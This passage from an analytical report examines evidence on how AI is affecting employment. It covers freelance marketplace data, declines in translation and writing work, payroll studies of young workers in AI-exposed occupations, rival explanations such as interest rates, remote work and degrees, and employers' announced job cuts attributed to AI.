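These falls came long before AI could do most freelance projects well. In October 2025, the best system completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. But many jobs on these marketplaces are smaller than the index's projects, and clients don't always need professional quality. A shop owner who used to pay $50 for a blog post might accept a slightly worse one for free.

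### From small jobs to the whole marketplace

Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (June 2025) reported on Upwork data that suggested AI was replacing only a limited range of work. The losses looked wider a year later in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), which cites the data company Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). In the first half of 2026, posts fell by another 19.1% overall and by 29.3% for entry-level work.

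These counts have no unexposed group for comparison, so they are weaker evidence about AI than the early studies. When nearly every category shrinks, the marketplace may be losing clients for other reasons. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, Upwork is getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google search. But the company told investors that AI had also reduced clients' activity on contracts worth $500 or less, and it cut its revenue forecast for 2026 partly because it expects AI to automate more work. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it has little reason to exaggerate how easily AI can replace freelancers, although its managers might prefer to blame AI for a bad year.

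The value of work on Upwork has fallen much less than the number of posts. In the second quarter of 2026, the value was about 4% lower, at $966 million, and the average client spent a record amount. Fiverr, which is better known for small jobs, had 2.4 million buyers in the year to September 2026, down from 3.3 million. Spending per buyer rose by 12.9% to $373, which implies that total spending on Fiverr fell by about 18%.

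Average spending per buyer can rise without anyone spending more. If one client spends $50 a year and another spends $600, the average is $325. If the first client starts using AI and leaves, the average rises to $600, even though freelancers earn $50 less in total.

### Bigger projects, but hardly better hourly rates

The study that OpenAI published with Upwork in November 2026 describes jobs in which clients ask for AI skills. Clients now want these skills in more kinds of work and combine tasks in new ways. For example, one project might include building an app with AI, connecting it to the company's existing system and testing it.

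MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the study's finding that AI-related posts had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same line of work and month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. When clients hired by the hour, AI-related contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to be buying more work per project rather than paying much more per hour. Companies with larger budgets may also be more likely to ask for AI, so AI may not be the cause of the difference.

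OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if readers believe that AI makes freelancers more valuable. OpenAI sells the AI, and Upwork, which is also an OpenAI customer, wants clients to keep hiring people. The small difference in hourly rates is more convincing because neither company gains from publishing it.

Upwork's annual Future Workforce Index (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. They may have earned more before they used AI, so this doesn't show that learning to use it would raise a particular freelancer's pay. Upwork also found that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings from such work rose by about 65%. Whether each freelancer earned more depends on how many people shared the work, and many people can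 learn to use an image generator quickly.

### When experience counts for less

AI can also hurt freelancers by making them easier to replace with cheaper ones, even if the number of jobs doesn't fall. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested this on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win each quarter from their profile, education, work history, ratings and hourly rate. They then measured how much each type of information contributed to the predictions, and compared how this changed after ChatGPT's release in types of work more and less exposed to AI.

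In the types of work most exposed to AI, the combined importance of everything except price in clients' hiring decisions fell by 7.8% relative to work with no exposure. The importance of price rose by 1.1%. Freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage in winning contracts, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. The effects grew until the end of the period, which suggests that clients were still adjusting.

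These are changes in how well a profile predicts contracts, not in pay, and a 7.8% fall leaves most of a profile's importance intact. The fall could also have another cause, since AI can polish anyone's profile and clients may trust the text less even if they care about skill as much as ever. But AI can't easily give a freelancer a better record of client ratings, and the shift towards cheaper freelancers fits the idea that clients now see less difference between freelancers' work.

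Siddiq and Zhang saw the profiles as of March 2026, not as clients saw them when making their decisions. This probably doesn't explain the result. The earliest profiles would differ most from their 2026 versions, so the error should make profiles look less important before ChatGPT, not more. A more serious problem is that the data omit freelancers who had closed their accounts by 2026. If many of them gave up because AI took their work, the study understates the harm.

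*Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that demand in exposed types of work fell by about 7% even among those who remained.

The result fits both Autor and Thompson's account of what happens when machines take over expert tasks and the call-centre study, in which novices gained most. It means a beginner with AI can offer work similar to an experienced freelancer's for half the price.

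### Translation

Translators have competed with machines for longer than most office workers have. Google Translate appeared in 2006 and was good enough for menus and hotel emails years before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets across the United States from 2010 to 2023. They estimated that each additional percentage point of machine translation use reduced growth in translators' employment by about 0.7 percentage points, resulting in about 28,000 fewer translation jobs than there would otherwise have been.

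The number of American translators and interpreters still grew in that period because companies and public services needed more translation. Most of the 28,000 jobs were therefore never created in the first place. As with bank tellers, growing employment hid the effect of automation.

Freelance work in translation and writing has since fallen outright. Inc. Russia cites Upwork figures and a survey of 1,800 freelancers, and Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports on contracts settled through the Polish platform Useme.

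| Measure and period | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork orders, November 2022 to February 2024 (Inc. Russia) | almost −20% | −33% |
| Orders reported by freelancers in October 2024 (Inc. Russia) | −29% | −20% |
| Upwork posts, 2025 (Huxiu) | −20% | −32% |
| Useme contracts, year to September 2026 (Rzeczpospolita) | −14% | −12% |

No row is strong evidence on its own, since each lacks a comparison group and the survey relies on freelancers' own reports. But the falls appear in different countries and by different measures. If both Upwork figures for writing are right and demand did not recover in between, the site had less than half as much writing work by the end of 2025 as before ChatGPT. The same Upwork figures show a 16% fall in orders for customer support, the work that the clerks in the earlier examples do.

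The table also doesn't show how translators' work has changed. Many agencies now have a machine translate the text and pay a person to correct it, which the industry calls post-editing. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour, or $30 an hour. If the agency pays 5 cents a word for post-editing, she must correct 600 words an hour to earn the same. If the machine's mistakes are subtle and she manages only 450, her pay falls to $22.50 an hour, but official statistics still count her as a translator.

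The Society of Authors, a British trade union that also represents translators and illustrators, surveyed about 800 of its members in early 2024. Of the translators, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Some translators are safer than others because their clients, such as courts or hospitals, may need a qualified person who is responsible for every word.

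### Illustration

In the same survey, 26% of illustrators reported losing work to AI, and 37% reported lower income because of it. Together with the 17% fall in job posts for image creation, this is good evidence that AI took some of their work early.

The figures for graphics work as a whole are less bleak. Graphics contracts on Useme rose by 4% in the year to September 2026, and their median value rose by 18%. Clients increasingly want graphic designers who can use AI. But the category is broad, so illustrators could lose work while designers who combine pictures, text and layout gain it. An illustrator who spent ten years developing a style might not want the new jobs, even if she could get them.

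Useme's largest category is now video production, where contracts rose by more than two thirds. AI speeds up editing and helps make advertisements, so clients may be ordering more videos because they are cheaper. A high demand elasticity would have this effect, but clients may also want more videos because social media sites favour them. If AI learns to make the whole video, the growth could end as it did for bank tellers.

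### How freelancers describe it

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of those 16 thought it mainly threatened other people, such as beginners or those who didn't update their skills.

Several freelancers described falling prices. One said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now did it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, as well as AI and template websites. Another said that when she asked a client why they had offered less, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The client may have been wrong, but the argument still lowered the price. Exposure scores based on what AI can do would not capture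 this kind of loss.

Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to work faster and stay competitive, but clients and competitors have the same tools, so prices fall for everyone. If a logo that took ten hours now takes one and its price falls from $50 to $5, the designer still earns $5 an hour but needs ten times as many clients to earn the same total.

The interviews are good evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does. Only three people directly described pressure on prices, and 25 of the 30 interviewees were students. Others found that AI changed the job instead of removing it. One developer said that clients build 60% to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. A beginner can't easily take that job, and the simple jobs she might have learned from are disappearing.

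### Did those who lost work find other work?

Some freelancers have tried to move into AI-related work. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of the marketplace Freelancer.com, finds that freelancers began to list more skills after they first bid for jobs involving ChatGPT. About half of those jobs involved building ChatGPT into software, which a translator can't learn to do in a few weeks. Listing a skill or bidding for a job also doesn't guarantee work. According to Huxiu, clients on Upwork ask for expert-level experience in almost half of AI-related IT projects.

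Switching to another kind of work may also help only briefly. One of Hasan's interviewees left graphic design for academic writing because AI had taken over so much basic design work, but writing is among the kinds of work for which demand has fallen most. A freelancer who moves from one kind of computer work to another may face competition from the same technology, unlike the young women who became typists instead of telephone operators.

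None of the platform data show what happened to people who left. They may have found salaried jobs, returned to their studies or stopped working.

### How far this applies to employees

Employers seem to cut outside workers first. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes Anthropic's interviews at 58 of its client firms. Nine had reduced their use of contractors, including developers, lawyers and customer-service staff, and one financial firm had let go well over a hundred contractors abroad. Only two firms had dismissed someone by eliminating their role entirely. Work that a firm can describe precisely enough to send abroad is also easier to give to AI.

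Unlike freelancers, employees do much of their work without a written brief, and they are slower and more expensive to dismiss. A 30% fall in freelance writing therefore doesn't imply that 30% of salaried writers will lose their jobs. But an employer can choose not to recruit almost as easily as a client can choose not to post a job. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that French vacancies have grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI.

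Some of the work that freelancers lose may go to employees. A marketing manager who used to order articles from a freelancer might now write them herself with ChatGPT, which adds slightly to her own work. If this is common, data from freelance markets overstate how much paid work is disappearing, at least until AI can do the manager's share as well.

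## Payroll and official employment records

If firms are mostly moving work from freelancers to their own staff, employment at those firms should hold up even as freelance work disappears. Payroll records can show whether it has held up. They don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, and they also reveal jobs that disappear because firms stop hiring. But they don't show why employment changed.

### The gap among young workers

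The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with over 26 million workers. To avoid mistaking new ADP clients for new jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure ratings and divided them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes customer-service representatives, accountants and software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and warehouse labourers.

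Employment in the sample showed no sign of widespread displacement. It rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth. These figures somewhat overstate job growth because the sample leaves out firms that closed. National payroll employment grew by 3.1% over the same period.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

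About half of the 19% gap is growth that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs became unemployed. Some of the gap may also come from young people choosing different work, because someone who becomes a nursing assistant instead of a receptionist lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in exposed jobs and 43 were in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. Young people's total employment therefore fell by only 2%, but employment grew in every older group, by 11% in one of them, so switching between occupations is probably not the whole explanation.

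Among more experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, employment in the same two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. A general decline in those occupations should have hurt these workers too, so it is a less likely explanation for beginners' difficulties. Something other than AI that mainly hurts beginners could still be the cause.

The gap has also grown, though less quickly than the headlines suggest. By a simple comparison, it was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The study's first version, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November version reported 16% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Those two figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm, so they are not directly comparable with the 19%.

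### Developers and customer-service staff

In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. They reported similar findings for customer service, the field in which the clerks in the earlier examples work.

Home health aides help people wash, dress and move around at home, which AI can hardly do. *The Canaries Dashboard* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly update of the main results, shows that employment in this occupation has now grown more for the youngest workers than for any other age group. Employers therefore still want young workers in some occupations.

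Young workers' employment grew more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI even outside the technology industry, where cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic might explain the fall among developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it grew by 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 19.0 points when they excluded computer occupations and 16.6 points when they excluded technology firms.

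### Fewer people hired, not more people dismissed

Anyone who was 23 in November 2022 was at least 26 by June 2026, so nearly everyone in the original group of young workers had grown too old for it, whether or not they kept their jobs. The size of the group in 2026 therefore depends mostly on how many younger people firms hired in the meantime.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hiring and departures separately. After 2022, workers of all ages left their firms less often. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, the opposite of what mass dismissals would cause. The employment gap between these groups opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, as happens when a manager stops replacing clerks who leave.

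Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found tentative evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with degrees. But their data suggest that AI has so far been more of a threat to people looking for a first job than to people who already have one.

A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young people in exposed jobs most. These jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would keep many of them out. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) describes such a slowdown in summer jobs for teenagers, even in industries that AI barely affects. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, so the timing of graduation is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

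### Jobs in which people hand tasks to AI

If AI is responsible, employment should fall mainly where people use AI to do tasks in a worker's place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Accountants and receptionists are among the occupations where people most often use Claude to automate tasks.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly a typical difference between occupations. The difference was under 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point for workers over 50. Complementary use had no clear link with young people's employment, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points more where it was common. Usage data from September 2025 to April 2026 gave similar results.

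This is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates or remote work would affect jobs in this pattern. But it isn't conclusive. The tasks that people hand to Claude may be routine ones that firms were already sending abroad or automating with ordinary software. Claude also classified the conversations itself, and many occupations had very few of them.

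Differences between states fit the same pattern. In the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of the workforce, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%. It fell least in the states with the least use. States that adopt AI early may also differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

One possible explanation is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. A new accounting graduate has learned rules that AI can also supply, while a colleague with twenty years' experience knows which client forgets to mention his second business. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model score about 7,500 job titles on how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely more on formal knowledge, and older workers'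 employment grew faster in jobs that rely more on experience. But the result for young people largely disappears after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Among young workers, starting salaries don't clearly depend on a job's exposure to AI. Firms may be slow to change pay, or AI may be removing both easy and expert tasks, which Autor and Thompson's theory predicts would push pay in opposite directions. The data include only base pay, so they would miss a cut in bonuses.

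### Could something else explain the gap?

Critics have proposed several other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested them by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, how much of its work people can do from home, and what share of its workers have degrees. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less young people's employment grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The first column uses a smaller set of firms with records since 2018.

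| Adjusting for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing costs more, firms may put off hiring beginners, who cost money to train. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall started in 2022, before ChatGPT. They argue that interest rates fit this timing better than AI does, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains.

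Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap. However, their sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rise in interest rates affected office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

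Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT. The ADP records show something similar. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, because office workers could work from home while restaurants closed. It has since fallen by about 30 points.

If the fall were only the end of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped after about 13 points. It reached that level around November 2022 and then continued for another 17 points over more than three years. This is good evidence against a simple return to normal, but weaker evidence that AI caused the fall, because other slow changes, such as the effects of school closures on students' skills, could have continued over the same years.

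A beginner who works from home can't easily ask the person at the next desk for help, so firms with many remote staff may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors shrank considerably once they accounted for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP data and got the opposite result. When they included both AI exposure and remote work, only AI exposure was associated with a falling share of young people among new hires. They also found the gap in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But the two groups define a junior worker differently, one by role and the other by age, and neither has shown that its data are better suited to the question, so remote work remains a plausible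 part of the explanation.

Adjusting for degrees reduces the gap by far the most, cutting it by half in one set of firms and by more than two thirds in the other, where the remaining gap could be due to chance. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, but not much more in the most exposed occupations than in the others. Perhaps the job market has worsened for young graduates in general.

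The adjustment is hard to interpret because occupations with more graduates also tend to be more exposed to AI. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates. If AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. If graduates have some separate problem, such as a worse education during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is the better one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also report that, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which a problem specific to graduates wouldn't explain.

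Young people in exposed jobs may work for firms that are doing badly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. In August 2025, this gave a decline of about 11% for the most exposed fifth. The same method applied to the latest data gives a decline of about 5%, which chance could easily explain. With less strict rules for which firms to include, the decline is about 7%, and chance is a less likely explanation. Under both sets of rules, the second most exposed fifth declined more than the most exposed, which weakens the case that exposure to AI drives the decline.

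Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI" in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They think the results are consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level jobs. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but nobody knows how much.

### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

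ADP's clients are larger than typical American firms, and the sample has too many manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey that had data up to 2024. These are the differences in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, in percentage points:

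| Part of the economy | ADP | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The national gap in the survey was only about a sixth as large as the one in ADP's payroll records, and chance could explain it. But the two sources agree closely on the white-collar industries where AI would be expected to matter most. In schools, hospitals and government offices, the survey shows a surplus of young workers rather than a shortfall. These employers may have hired some of the young people whom banks and consultancies did not.

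The survey figures are also uncertain. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affected its 2024 population totals, and it advises against comparing totals across years. Counting the survey's respondents without the Bureau's adjustments roughly doubles the national gap to 4.7 points, which is still much smaller than ADP's.

The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which use administrative records instead of a survey, have better coverage. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) uses them to study early-career hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that she found fewer young people entering entry-level jobs, and that her data show broadly the same pattern by age and AI exposure as ADP's. She also found that interest rates explained little of this pattern, but that some of the differences began before ChatGPT.

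Tucker's data make it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to ADP's clients. But the data record workers' industries, not their occupations, so a bank's programmers and security guards count as equally exposed. The data are therefore better evidence for the direction of the ADP result than for its size.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies the whole American labour market, partly by measuring how workers are spread across occupations. If AI were rapidly eliminating some kinds of work, this mix should change unusually quickly. In October 2025 the Budget Lab reported no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

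EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports similar results a year later. The Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations had changed, but not in a way that clearly followed the arrival of AI. This is good evidence against mass displacement by autumn 2026, especially since AI had improved so much between the two reports.

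Recent graduates should be a more sensitive test. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, and several well-known executives expected it to rise sharply when the next class graduated. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked the official survey data for June to August 2026 and found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

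Official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations with more remote work, which gives Lambert and Schindler some support.

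These results are reassuring about unemployment, but the survey includes few recent graduates in any one occupation, so it could miss a moderate increase. If graduates who can't find office jobs take jobs in shops instead, they may push other young people out of work. Unemployment could then rise in both groups, and comparing them would understate the effect.

The most precise result comes from Denmark, where the government keeps detailed records of everyone's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support and software development, and linked their answers to these records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

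This is stronger evidence than most null results, since many studies find no effect only because their data are too imprecise to detect one. But the surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to help with their work and AI agents could finish very little of it. Workers saved only about 3% of their time on average, so large effects on jobs would have been surprising. The study can't show what happens when AI does much more of the work.

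### Firms that adopt AI and grow

Researchers can also compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Revelio Labs (2026), a company that sells workforce data, reports that employment rose by 27% at firms that had adopted AI successfully.

This figure covers only firms that adopted AI "successfully", so it is nearly useless as evidence of what AI does to employment. A firm that bought AI, lost customers and dismissed half its staff wouldn't normally be included. Even a count of all the firms that adopted AI would have a selection problem, because growing firms have more money for new technology and more reason to try it. If a firm growing by 20% a year bought an AI system and a shrinking firm didn't, the first would employ more people a year later even if nobody ever used the system.

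*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measures adoption by how much firms spend on AI. Spending is more reliable than managers' reports that they use AI, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because a firm that can afford more AI can probably afford more staff too.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues predicted which European firms would adopt AI from how many similar American firms had done so, in order to leave out a European firm's own reasons for adopting, such as a good year. They found that AI raised output per worker by about 4% and did not reduce employment at the firms that used it. The method works only if whatever led the American firms to adopt AI did not also affect hiring in Europe, and a worldwide boom in an industry could easily do both.

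Comparisons between firms also cannot easily show how AI affects total employment. If an office uses AI to answer customers' emails more cheaply, it may win clients from its competitors and hire more clerks, while the competitors dismiss theirs. There may then be fewer clerks in total, even though the firm with AI employs more.

### Goldman's estimate of jobs lost each month

In April 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had replaced about 25,000 U.S. jobs a month over the previous year, according to *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026). After subtracting the jobs that AI created by making workers more productive, they estimated a net loss of about 16,000 a month, which implies that AI added about 9,000.

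The net loss is small, at 192,000 jobs over a year, or about 0.1% of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* (2026) puts the effect on the unemployment rate at 0.1 percentage point. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two months later the bank lowered its estimate to about 11,000 jobs a month, but still expected young workers to suffer most.

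Goldman's economists used an index to sort occupations by whether AI is likely to replace workers or help them. They then inferred AI's effect from how employment changed in each group, rather than counting individual jobs. If a company moved customer-service jobs abroad, the estimate could wrongly attribute those losses to AI. It could also be too low if the index gives a low score to occupations where AI has begun to replace workers. The estimate is a reasonable guess at the scale of the effect, but a change from 16,000 to 11,000 in two months shouldn't be taken as evidence that AI is becoming less of a threat.

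Even a small net loss of jobs can be serious for the workers who lose theirs, and they are usually not the ones who get the new jobs. According to Fortune (2026), displaced workers in Goldman's study of earlier technologies took about a month longer than others to find a job, and many moved into more routine work.

### How all of these results can be true

A 19% gap among young workers can exist without a visible effect on the labour market as a whole, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs, so the affected group is less than 6% of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would amount to little more than 1% of total employment. Over 43 months, that is about 0.03% a month, far too little to notice among the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

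Unemployment figures can also miss jobs that employers never fill. Suppose an insurance company would normally hire six young clerks this year but uses AI instead. Of those six, three work in shops or cafés, one stays at university, one gives up looking for work and one keeps looking. Only the last counts as unemployed. The company has six fewer young clerks than it would have, although it dismissed nobody and its experienced staff are as busy as ever.

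People who already have jobs may notice the change only when they try to move. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined official surveys with measures of AI exposure and adoption. They found that since language models appeared, the rates at which workers find jobs and switch jobs have fallen more for those with high exposure and adoption than for other groups. These workers have also increasingly changed what they do within the same job. An accountant might keep her position and use AI every day, but find that far fewer firms would hire her if she left. Revelio Labs reports that demand for new employees in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 36% relative to the least exposed since November 2022.

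The measurements are therefore compatible, but the explanations conflict. Lambert and Schindler's results suggest that remote work accounts for much of the weak hiring of juniors, while those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest it accounts for little. To settle this, researchers would need frequent records of nearly every American worker's age, occupation and employer. ADP records occupations, but only for its clients' employees, while the Census Bureau's administrative data cover far more employers but omit occupations.

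## What employers and workers report

Payroll records show that firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but they don't show why. The managers who made the hiring decisions may know the reason, and many have given one to the public, to investors or in surveys. Workers who lost jobs have their own views. Both groups can be wrong, and managers often benefit from the reason they give.

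### How Challenger counts job cuts

No US government agency counts the jobs that AI has eliminated. The nearest substitute is a monthly report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. The report adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. AI has been one of these reasons since 2023.

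The report counts planned job cuts rather than actual job losses. CME Group (2026) explains that an announced cut may remove a vacant post, take weeks or months to happen, or never happen. The count also includes some workers who accept early retirement.

The job cuts listed by reason in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) add up to the total, so each cut is counted under exactly one reason. If an insurer loses customers, buys software that reads claims, and cuts 1,000 jobs, all 1,000 are counted under either "AI" or "market conditions", depending on how the insurer describes them.

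The categories have also shifted. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) lists 17,375 cuts due to AI in the first nine months of that year and another 20,219 due to "technological updates" that probably included AI. In the first five months of 2026, employers attributed only 1,353 cuts to technological updates. They may have started to say "AI" where they used to say "new software". Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, from 54,694 to 142,393, but the rise is closer to 90% if technological updates count as AI too.

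### From 40% in May to 3% in October

These are the figures for 2026. A few of them follow by subtraction from Challenger's running totals.

| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
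| July | 10,970 | about 33,000 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | about 53,000 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

AI was the reason US employers gave most often for job cuts every month from March to July, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* for July. It fell to fourth in August, according to the firm's *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). By the end of October, market and economic conditions had become the leading reason for the year to date, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026).

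AI's usefulness can't have changed much between October and November, so the monthly share must depend mostly on which companies happened to announce cuts. In May, technology firms accounted for 38,242 of the cuts. In November the largest group was makers of consumer products, with 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble announced plans that month to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790, and Challenger may list cuts under the state where a company is headquartered. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably explains much of the November jump, and some of the jobs it covers will exist for another three or four years.

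November may still mark a change in which industries blame AI for job cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing it, "not just technology companies" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts, their highest monthly total on record.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from 1,170,821 in the same months of 2025. The fall is weaker evidence against mass displacement than it looks, because more than half of it came from government, which had announced almost 300,000 cuts in those months of 2025, when the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce. Without government, cuts fell by a little under a quarter. Retail and warehousing account for most of that remaining fall.

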